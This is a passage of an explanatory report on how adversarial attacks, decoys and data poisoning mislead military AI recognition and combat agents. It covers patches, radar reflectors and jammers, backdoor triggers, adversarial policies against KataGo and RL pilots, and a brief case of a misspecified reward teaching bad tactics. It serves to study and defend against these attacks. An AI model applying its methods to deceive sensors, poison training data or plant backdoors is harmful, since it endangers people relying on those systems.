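Keeping everything secret from the attacker raised the network's accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points. Even the least informed attacker left the network close to useless, since guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then heavily blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, and accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. They tested only digital attacks on small photographs, and they warn that the numbers will differ for other models.

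An attacker also needs to know less if one change works on many inputs. A universal perturbation is a single d that raises the average loss over a collection of inputs, so the attacker can prepare it before the sensor has recorded anything. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applies this idea to road signs, using plain black or white stickers that don't need a separate design for each kind of sign.

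Bowen Peng and colleagues tried universal black-box attacks on SAR recognisers in 2022. Browne and colleagues report that the attacks changed the images too faintly for a person to notice, but made the software misclassify military vehicles such as tanks up to 64 per cent of the time. That figure is a best case for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues noted in the same year that all the successful attacks they knew of on classifiers trained with MSTAR, the public radar collection, had been digital. An opponent in the field would have to make the right faint pattern reach a moving radar receiver, which is much harder than editing a file.

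### A patched Jeep and a drone

Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disrupt a detector. They attached patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed the Jeep in high desert from a drone flying at up to 400 feet. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of images, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three.

When the team added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero in all three models. The printed patches were much less reliable. From about 100 feet, they made two of the detectors treat the Jeep as two separate objects. From higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. One detector often called the Jeep a building even without a patch, so some of the errors came from distribution shift rather than the patches.

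The study concludes that a patch meant to fool a distant surveillance aircraft might have to be at least as large as a football field, which would be too large for anything that moves. The estimate depends on both the camera and the distance, because a longer lens can resolve the same pattern from farther away. The number of pixels across the target is the measure that carries over to other cameras and distances.

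Printed patches are a doubtful threat in air combat beyond visual range. A fighter 15 metres long seen from the side at 60 kilometres spans 0.25 milliradians. If each pixel of an infrared sensor covered 0.1 milliradians, the fighter would be two or three pixels long, too small to show a pattern. An infrared sensor also records heat, so coloured ink at the same temperature as the surrounding paint may hardly show. Patches are a more plausible threat to an uncrewed aircraft that inspects parked aircraft or vehicles from nearby.

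Repeated looks can help either the detector or the attacker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to build a track. Their calculation treats each frame as independent, but a patch that works on one frame will probably work on the next, since the angle and light have barely changed.

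The effect of an attack also depends on how the software combines frames. Suppose that stickers fool it on 84.8 per cent of frames, as they did with the American-sign classifier, and that the frames are independent. Five frames then have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, which may be enough to reveal a hidden object. But if the software takes a majority vote on the object's identity, it will choose the false label 97 per cent of the time. Repeated frames therefore protect better against hiding an object than against giving it a false identity.

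### Radar echoes and radio signals

An opponent can alter a radar image only by changing the energy that reaches the receiver. Zhang and colleagues simulated the simplest way to do this, a small metal corner reflector that appears as a bright spot. They trained a detector to find and name the ten MSTAR vehicles in larger scenes and scored it by mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if the software both locates the vehicle and names it correctly.

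The detector scored 57 per cent without reflectors and 32 per cent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent on such images. A bright spot may also draw an analyst's attention to the place the opponent wants to hide.

Transmitters that put false echoes into a radar image are a more serious problem, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these would deceive a human analyst too. They conclude that learned recognition adds little to the weaknesses radar already has. This is less reassuring in the study's own scenario, where people review only the objects that the software reports and so never see a vehicle that it misses.

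The study's experiments with voice recordings suggest that an opponent may not need sophisticated mathematics. A public program that identifies speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on ordinary recordings in Mandarin. An almost inaudible adversarial change lowered this to 70 per cent. Adding static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. Cutting the rate by a tenth caused much of that drop, and a listener would not notice the difference.

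The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. When the team sent recordings over a small radio, static also ruined the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips. Newer attacks that Zhang and colleagues review succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played aloud, but mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

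These results leave two gaps for air combat. Zhang and colleagues did not study software that identifies radars from their emissions, the kind Lockheed Martin flew in the F-35 test. They also considered only attacks that hide an object, and left deception for later work. An opponent who makes a hostile aircraft look friendly, or a friendly one look hostile, may gain more than an opponent who only hides an aircraft.

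### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also interfere before the system is in use. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker.

Suppose a program tells two types of radar apart by one measurement, assigning each new signal to the type whose average is nearer. It has 100 recordings of each type, with averages of 10 and 20, so the dividing line is 15. An opponent slips in ten false recordings labelled as the first type, each with a value of 32. This raises the first average to 12 and the dividing line to 16, so signals of the second type that fall between 15 and 16 are now misidentified as the first type.

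An engineer who plotted the data would notice ten recordings at 32, but a backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that carry both a rare mark and a false label, and the model learns to give that label whenever it detects the mark. The model can still do well on the test data, where the mark does not appear.

Attackers can poison the data that a system collects for itself, according to a CSET paper cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, so they do not always have to break into a network. This matters for the F-35 model because engineers retrained it after a flight, using emitters it had just encountered. An opponent controls what its own radars transmit, and could send misleading signals in peacetime so that they end up in the training data for the next version. This is an inference from how the system works, and no public account describes anyone doing it.

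Zhang and colleagues leave out attacks from inside the network, partly because an intruder could do more destructive things than alter a few pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that the mathematical attacks in academic papers may fail in the real world, but argues that an attacker with network access would often find it more practical to attack the data, software or hardware around the model. An intruder who changes some labels, rather than destroying a system, may go unnoticed for months.

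### What the defences gain and cost

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it. For each example they look for the worst change within the limit e, and then adjust the model's weights θ to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + d), y), where the maximum is over all d with |d_i| ≤ e.

Searching for the worst alteration during training adds several calculations to each step, and the model often loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Retraining the radar detector on reflectors was simpler because it used one fixed alteration, and it recovered 24 of the 25 points lost. That gain applies to the reflectors included in the retraining. The engineers did not test larger ones that might cover a vehicle's echo completely.

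Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to the radio and radar war of the 1940s, in which the side that reacted faster had the advantage. They estimate that once engineers know about an attack, they need days to weeks to develop a software patch or other countermeasure, and that installing a software update then takes hours. The time needed to detect the attack is unpredictable and depends partly on luck.

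A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size can alter the answer. In the linear example, no change with e = 0.01 can move the score by more than 1.0. A reading that scores 1.2 is therefore safe from every attack of that size, including ones not yet invented. For a deep network, engineers have to calculate an upper limit on how fast the score can change anywhere near the reading. This takes a lot of computation, and the limit is often so far above the true maximum that it certifies only very small changes.

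The guarantee also doesn't cover stickers, which change a few inputs a lot. If a sticker changed 20 of the 1,000 inputs by 1.0 each, and their weights were also 0.1, it could move the score by 2.0. The reading certified at 1.2 would then get the wrong label.

Defenders can also process or check the input before the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it lowered the network's normal accuracy by 20 per cent. For voice recordings, a simple statistical comparison separated the crude alterations from ordinary recordings, but the adversarial alteration was much harder to detect.

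The team also considered dividing the training data among several models and keeping some in reserve, in case an opponent stole the one in use. Under the black-box attack, a model trained on all the data was right 18 per cent of the time, while models trained on a third of it were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time. Keeping a reserve would therefore protect against theft, but it would make every model weaker against an opponent who had stolen nothing.

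Zhang and colleagues' preferred defence is sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor. A printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar. If three sensors each misread a target 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the same conditions mislead all three, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single sensor.

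The study's example shows how fusion can fail without any attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep an object's track even when its classification changes. They do not measure how well fusion would protect against a deliberate attack.

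Existing defences against these attacks are incomplete at best, according to a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported by the law firm Baker Botts. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It also recommends that testers attack the AI component as part of ordinary security testing.

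### From GARD's tools to SABER's field tests

DARPA has funded two programmes on the problem. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked on defences and ways to measure them. NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue* lists what GARD released to other researchers. Armory is a platform for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains tools for attack and defence. APRICOT is a collection of images for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors. GARD also passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office. These resources make it easier to test whether a defence works, but they are not a defence that an air force could install.

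The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test the attacks on working machines. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. DARPA concludes from this that the risk on the battlefield is largely unknown, whereas Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attacks that hide objects are a smaller risk than academic papers imply. The Jeep test supports RAND's view for patches seen from a distance, but there is too little public evidence on false identities and radar signals to go beyond DARPA's position.

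SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team will combine physical objects, adversarial mathematics, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and neglected the sensors, data links and software around it.

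The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an uncrewed ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail its mission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive different amounts of information about each system and must consider several sensors. The exercises could therefore use real vehicles to repeat RAND's comparison of informed and uninformed attackers.

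Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the three weights are equal, T and C are both 0.6, and an attack slows the vehicle from 5 to 3 metres a second, so P is also 0.6. R is then about 1.67. A better attack that slows the vehicle to 1.5 metres a second raises R to 2.0.

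That is a 20 per cent increase, the target for the third of the four experiments in each exercise. The team would get the same increase if it halved its preparation time and the vehicle went no slower. R measures how good the attackers have become, so assessing how vulnerable the vehicle is also requires the speeds.

SABER had not produced public results by the spring of 2026. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a contract notice, records a 1 February award to BAE Systems. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with the February award, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until late November 2027. The Air Force is due to choose the main software supplier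 for its first uncrewed combat jets by then.

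## How do decoys and false signals mislead automatic recognition?

An opponent who knows nothing about a model can still deceive it by changing what its sensor measures. The opponent can set out a false object, hide a real one, or copy the signals the sensor uses to distinguish real objects from false ones. These methods require knowledge of the sensor but almost none of the software behind it. Unlike a sticker computed to exploit a flaw in a particular model, a perfect decoy would fool even a model without flaws, because it produces the same sensor reading as a real aircraft.

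Bayes' theorem shows what a decoy has to achieve. For an object that is either real or a decoy,

odds that it is real = (number of real objects / number of decoys) × Π P(reading_i | real) / P(reading_i | decoy).

Multiplying the sensors' ratios assumes that their errors are independent. If a decoy perfectly copies what one sensor measures, that sensor's ratio is 1 and its reading doesn't change the odds. Suppose an airfield holds one real bomber and two painted outlines that an overhead camera cannot distinguish from it. After the camera's reading, the chance that any one of the three shapes is the bomber is still one in three. A second sensor reports a raised body for 95 per cent of real aircraft and 5 per cent of paintings. A positive reading from it multiplies a shape's odds of being the bomber by 19, which raises the chance to about 90 per cent.

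### Flares, replayed pulses and false positions

A flare burns hotter than an engine, so it draws away a missile that steers towards the brightest source of heat. Later missiles compare the source's brightness at two infrared wavelengths, or track how it moves, because a flare slows sharply after it leaves the aircraft. Engineers can write these checks as rules, but a seeker that uses machine learning has to learn them from its training data. If few of the training examples contain flares, the seeker may follow the brightest shape.

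Radar decoys exploit the way a radar measures distance. An echo that returns after time t comes from a range of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A jammer can record the radar's pulse and send back a delayed copy, which creates a false target farther away. A delay of 10 microseconds puts the false target 1.5 kilometres behind the jammer. The jammer has to predict the next pulse to put a false target in front of itself, and the radar can make that difficult by varying its pulses.

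The same trick can break an existing track. The jammer first returns a copy with almost no delay but more power than the real echo, so the radar's tracking window settles on the copy. It then gradually lengthens the delay to drag the window away from the aircraft, and stops transmitting.

Software can catch a crude replay by comparing two measurements of speed, one from the change in range over time and the other from the shift in the echo's frequency. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a target closing at 300 metres a second should shift the frequency by 20 kilohertz. If the shift is missing, the target is probably false, but a better jammer alters the frequency too.

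A towed decoy is a small transmitter on a cable behind the aircraft. It flies at the aircraft's speed, so a speed check does not expose it. A flying decoy has its own engine and route, and it needs only a modest device to look large on radar. A corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, has a radar cross-section of up to about 4πa⁴/3λ², where a is the length of its edges and λ is the radar's wavelength. With 15-centimetre edges and the same 3-centimetre wavelength, that is 2.4 square metres, within the range textbooks commonly give for a small fighter without stealth shaping.

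Flying decoys can help an attacker even if defenders soon recognise them, because someone has to check each one. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that crews defending bases against drones have a handful of minutes to pick out a threat from balloons, rubbish bags and airliners. Moore added that the crews sometimes shout across the room because each sensor has its own screen.

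Opponents can also falsify identity and position. Civil aircraft broadcast both without encryption, so a suitable transmitter can imitate an airliner that doesn't exist. False satellite-navigation signals can make a real aircraft broadcast the wrong position. Military IFF codes change with time, so a recorded reply soon stops working. Software can check a broadcast position against radar or the direction the signal came from, but a system trained on peacetime recordings, in which broadcasts are nearly always true, may learn to give such checks little weight.

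Models that identify radars by their emissions, like the one Lockheed Martin flew in the F-35, have a similar problem. If a drone transmits a recording of an airliner's weather radar, the model can identify the signal correctly and the crew can still mistake the drone for an airliner, so identifying signals more accurately would not prevent the mistake.

### How many decoys did NATO hit in Kosovo?

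After the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, NATO claimed to have disabled 150 of an estimated 400 Yugoslav tanks. Its commander soon cut the figure to 110, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. A NATO pilot recalled in NDU Press (2019) that decoys became more common as the war went on. A Serbian general admitted to losing only seven tanks, and the reporter of The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* found no reason to dispute him on a 400-mile tour of the bombed areas.

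NATO sent 35 experts to 429 locations that July. The Independent gave their findings on 181 reported strikes against tanks and self-propelled guns:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destruction confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit validated by several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Without the duplicates, 162 reports remain, and the nine known decoys make up about 6 per cent of them. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43 per cent. It would be higher if decoys had also fooled the sources used to validate some of the 67 validated hits. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that armies routinely clear wrecks from a battlefield, so a missing wreck may mean the Serbs towed a real tank away.

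The dispute grew in May 2000, when, according to Dejevsky's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (2000), Newsweek obtained an internal report that logged 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine replied in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* that Newsweek had a working draft from August 1999, which covered only mobile targets. A critic countered in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the documents supported 77 tank kills, and that Corley's team had reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes first logged as multiple hits.

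The case shows that decoys can fool people, since pilots and analysts chose these targets without learned recognition software. It does not show how easily decoys fooled pilots. The dispute was about destroyed tanks, so settling it would not give the number of decoys struck, and even an exact count would leave out the decoys that pilots recognised and ignored.

### Painted bombers and tyres in the war in Ukraine

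Satellite images of Russia's Engels-2 airbase appeared to show three Tu-95 bombers in one parking bay, but two were painted on the tarmac (Evans, 2023, *Russia's painted silhouette bombers as decoys against Ukraine drones*). Analysts with time to study the images recognised the trick. A missile or drone in its last seconds of flight has less time and perhaps a worse view, so the paint might still fool it.

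Russian crews had also laid car tyres over the wings and bodies of real bombers. A NATO official told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, "We believe it's meant to protect against drones", but said the alliance did not know whether it would work. An independent researcher in the same report suggested that the tyres might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft.

The War Zone's 2023 article *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* argued that Russia most likely put tyres on its bombers to counter image-matching missiles. These missiles compare an infrared picture of the target with a stored library of images, and tyres would break up the aircraft's outline. The timing fitted this explanation, because Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles with infrared seekers and Russia had recovered one largely intact. The article acknowledged that the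 tyres might have another purpose.

A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) claimed that Moore had confirmed this explanation. In the CSIS transcript, Moore called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes many computer-vision models struggle to recognise the plane, but in that passage she did not mention Russia or say why anyone had put the tyres there. Her remark is official evidence that tyres can disrupt recognition, but not of Russia's intention. Neither the article nor the transcript shows that a weapon missed because of the tyres.

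The effect would also depend on the weapon. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a Ukrainian drone whose pilot chose the target, and simple software then kept the drone centred on those pixels. Such software doesn't have to recognise a bomber, so tyres would probably not affect it much. A painted bomber would have to fool the pilot.

Moore was more concerned about how long it takes to correct a model. If users need six months to get a model that recognises aircraft under tyres, the opponent can cover them with something else the next day. CENTCOM therefore planned a trial for October 2024 in which five groups of users would try five companies' tools for labelling new images and retraining models without an engineer's help. Faster retraining would reduce how long each trick works. As in the F-35 test, it would also shift some of the risk to the labelling,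 since a user might label a painted outline "aircraft".

### Eight Marines and a detector trained on walking

In the best-known example of people evading a learned detector, Marines got past an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box. The story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. His source was Phil Root, who had managed Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave infantry squads robots and sensors. Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

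For six days, engineers collected data while a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach and touch it without being noticed. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to the extract in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Root said, "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected." Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself.

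The Marines probably beat the detector in 2018 or early 2019. Browne and colleagues date the test to 2023, but that is when the book came out, on 28 February. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) announced the programme's first week-long test with Marines that November, and DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes another in early 2019. Neither announcement mentions the Marines beating the detector, but Root had moved to a different office by June 2019, according to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*.

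The Marines deliberately created distribution shift with somersaults and boxes, and they needed no mathematics to do it. If the same squad supplied the training data and then attacked, as the story implies, its members knew exactly what data the detector was trained on, an advantage few opponents would have.

Eight successes are also a small sample. Even if the attempts had been independent, the detector's true chance of spotting such a Marine could have been as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some Marines moved in pairs, so their attempts were not independent. The retellings omit how often the system detected Marines who walked normally and how often it raised false alarms. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on more varied pictures would probably recognise a somersaulting person, though any camera would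 see little of a person inside a closed box.

### What a person would notice

The detector had learned what walking people look like, so it missed Marines who hid under a box or approached disguised as a fir tree. Root could hear the Marines under the box giggling. A sentry would probably have investigated either disguise without having seen it before, because a sentry knows that boxes do not laugh and trees do not walk. A learned system is easier to deceive than a person when the disguise is absurd but does not match anything the system learned to report.

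Pilots have a similar advantage in the air when a false track contradicts what else they know. Browne and colleagues claim that experienced pilots can tell when a display is wrong, but they base this on professional experience and do not measure how often pilots succeed.

Machines have the advantage when the evidence is too faint, too fast or too plentiful for a person. Software can compare the two speeds of a radar target on every pulse throughout a long patrol. It can also combine data from wavelengths that people cannot see. Moore justified computer vision by saying that CENTCOM collects more imagery than people can efficiently sift.

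General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, expected advanced algorithms to make crude decoys useless. The War Zone quotes him as saying that an opponent would immediately discount an inflatable F-35, and that a decoy should also copy the real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", its normal routine. In the Bayes formula, each additional signal the software checks adds a ratio that the decoy must bring close to 1. Allvin was describing what his service should plan for and gave no test results.

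### One mistake in every aircraft

Supporters of uncrewed jets count it as an advantage that software can copy a new skill to every aircraft, as Browne and colleagues acknowledge. But copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose that a new decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one observer, and that 20 observers meet it. On average it fools two, whether they are people or copies of a program. The difference lies in how the errors cluster:

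variance in the number fooled = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Here n is the number of observers, p is the chance of fooling each one, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of 20 observers. If they are analysts who err independently, ρ is 0, the variance in the number fooled is 1.8, and the decoy fools more than five of them only about 1 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one system that always give the same answer, ρ is 1 and the variance is 36, because the decoy fools all 20 one time in ten and none of them otherwise.

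An opponent can choose when to rely on a decoy design that has a one-in-ten chance of working. If it tries ten unrelated designs, each with that chance, the probability that at least one works is 65 per cent. If it can see which one drew a missile or changed an aircraft's course, it can build many more of that design before the next attack. Fooling one human analyst is weaker evidence that the same design will fool another.

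Real correlations lie between these extremes. Copies of a program see an object from different angles and ranges, so they will not all make the same error. People's errors are also correlated, because they share training, briefings and intelligence reports, and the same wooden tanks may have fooled many pilots over Kosovo. Corrections to shared software also spread quickly. The danger is greatest after an opponent discovers a weakness and before a fix is installed, which is why Moore's six-month delay matters so much. Buying from a second supplier would help only if its software made different errors, and two models trained on the same recordings might make the same ones.

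### A fair contest between analysts and software

Decoys fooled people long before learned systems existed, so a successful decoy is not in itself an argument against AI. The evidence from Kosovo supports this point, but neither it nor the Marines' test shows whether people or learned systems are easier to fool, because the Kosovo survey had no learned recogniser and the Marines' test had no human sentry for comparison.

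A fair experiment would give analysts and software the same mixture of real objects and decoys, seen through the same sensors and under the same time limit. Some decoys would be designed to fool people and others to fool software, since using only one kind would favour one side. The experiment would then be repeated after both sides had seen the decoys, recording how long analysts took to learn to recognise them and how long engineers took to retrain the software.

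A study comparing recognition software with human analysts would need to report the share of real objects and the share of decoys that each accepts as real. If the software accepts 95 per cent of real aircraft and 40 per cent of decoys, while the analysts accept 80 and 25 per cent, the analysts may be better at telling the two apart, or they may only be more cautious. To find out, the researchers could raise the software's threshold until it also accepted 80 per cent of real aircraft, then compare the shares of decoys accepted. They would also have to test many analysts and many copies of the software against each decoy, because an average error rate would not show whether one decoy design fooled every copy at once.

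## How do learned combat pilots and battle planners go wrong?

The failures described so far start when software misidentifies a sensor reading. Software that flies or plans can also go wrong when every reading is correct, because it has to choose actions whose results depend on what other people and machines do next. A learned pilot may lose to an opponent who makes moves it never saw in training. A planning tool may produce a strike plan that looks complete but ignores the cloud over the target.

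### How a combat agent learns

Engineers usually train a combat agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn more reward. At each step t the simulation is in a state s_t, which in a dogfight includes the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. The agent chooses an action a_t, such as a stick and throttle setting, and receives a reward r_t, a number that the engineers have defined in advance. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average of

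G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, the rate at which Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent acted, a penalty one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. An agent trained with those settings would give up almost nothing now to keep the speed it will need ten seconds later. A badly designed reward can also teach an agent bad tactics. If engineers reward every second with the opponent in front of the guns and forget to penalise collisions, flying straight at the opponent may score well.

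An agent flying a real aircraft rarely receives the full state of its environment. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on such agents, therefore separates the state from the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the agent. It lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An enemy aircraft is part of the agent's environment, so its pilot can attack the agent just by manoeuvring.

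The agent also needs opponents to train against. In self-play, it fights copies of itself, often including older versions, so its opponents improve as it does. Engineers may add scripted opponents.

### Unbeaten in training

Rock, paper, scissors shows why a good record against training opponents puts no limit on later losses. Take an agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Against an opponent who always plays paper, its average score per round is

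0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25.

The engineers might not find out until that opponent turned up, as the agent's results against other opponents look respectable.

| Opponent | Agent's average score per round |
|---|---|
| Plays all three equally | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |

Let u(π, μ) be policy π's average score against opponent μ. Testing a policy against a few opponents estimates its average score against those opponents, but the damage an enemy can do depends on the minimum of u over every possible μ, which may be far lower. The agent's exploitability is the gap between that minimum and the score that perfect play would guarantee. Perfect play in this game mixes the three moves equally and guarantees 0. The agent's minimum is −0.25, so its exploitability is 0.25.

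Self-play would find this weakness, because a copy that started playing paper would win. The agent would then shift towards scissors, its copies towards rock, and so on. In a game this small, averaging over the whole history can bring the agent close to the equal mix. A dogfight has far too many possible sequences of moves for that, and self-play covers only those that its improving players happen to produce. The players soon stop using manoeuvres that look hopeless against a competent pilot, so the agent may never learn to counter them.

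### Winning by playing badly

An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that makes a learned opponent play badly. To find one, researchers stop the opponent from learning, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an attacker to beat it. The attacker does not alter the opponent's code or sensor readings.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained attackers to beat simulated players that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground throughout and moved its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over. It won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The attackers needed less than 3 per cent as much training as their victims had received.

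The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker but nearly always beat the adversarial one, so seeing the adversarial blocker's strange movements had caused the falls. Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker also worked, but the researchers then trained a new adversarial blocker that beat the retrained runner.

Similar attacks also work against very strong programs, such as KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. An early version exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go, so its wins were weak evidence about how well KataGo judges positions. The later version won by capturing stones. It let KataGo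 surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

The attacking program plays Go so poorly that an amateur can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the amateur. Buyers can therefore learn little from a system's overall strength about how easily it can be exploited.

Browne and colleagues cite this work but claim that amateurs won 97 per cent of the games. The trained attacking program won those games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick from the program's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player. Browne and colleagues' argument largely survives the correction, because one skilled person could still use the weakness unaided once a program had found it.

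KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. Go is an easy case for a defender because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and practice games are quick to generate.

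Wang and colleagues also had the advantage of being able to play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo and look up how it would respond to any position. Without further training, their attacking program won only a few per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs. An air force that keeps its agents out of an opponent's hands therefore makes their weaknesses considerably harder to find.

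### Experiments closer to aircraft

The three recent studies closest to air combat, described below, are all simulations, and none involves a fighter. But they suggest that the weakness is not limited to Go.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders instead of opponents to disrupt a learned system, the victim. A bystander takes no part in the victim's task but can move around in the same space. The researchers rewarded it when the victim suffered damage or took longer to finish. They report that this cut the victims' winning rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps in the war game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenes. Adding bystanders or giving the victim a harder task made the attack easier. If the effect carried over to air combat, an opponent might disturb a learned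 pilot with a drone that posed as civil traffic and never attacked.

A more direct attack comes from Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses a language model, software that generates text, to write several reward functions for the attacker. It trains an attacker briefly on each, keeps the best and asks for improved versions. To find the moments when a mistake costs the victim most, the researchers replace its actions with random ones and measure how far its results fall. The last stage of training gives the attacker a reward that is roughly

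(change in the victim's actions) − (change in the victim's observations),

so the attacker looks for small movements that provoke large reactions. Jiang and colleagues claim higher success rates than earlier methods in several environments. Their attacker can see everything that the victim observes, however, and an enemy pilot would have to guess most of it.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) examines corrupted observations. A simulated drone must reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. It receives the obstacle's position and velocity through the unencrypted broadcasts that airliners also use. An attacker either falsifies those broadcasts or alters the drone's observations with the gradient method described earlier for images.

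As a defence, Panda and Guo train several policies while an adversary controls part of the steering:

action = (1 − α) × agent's choice + α × adversary's choice.

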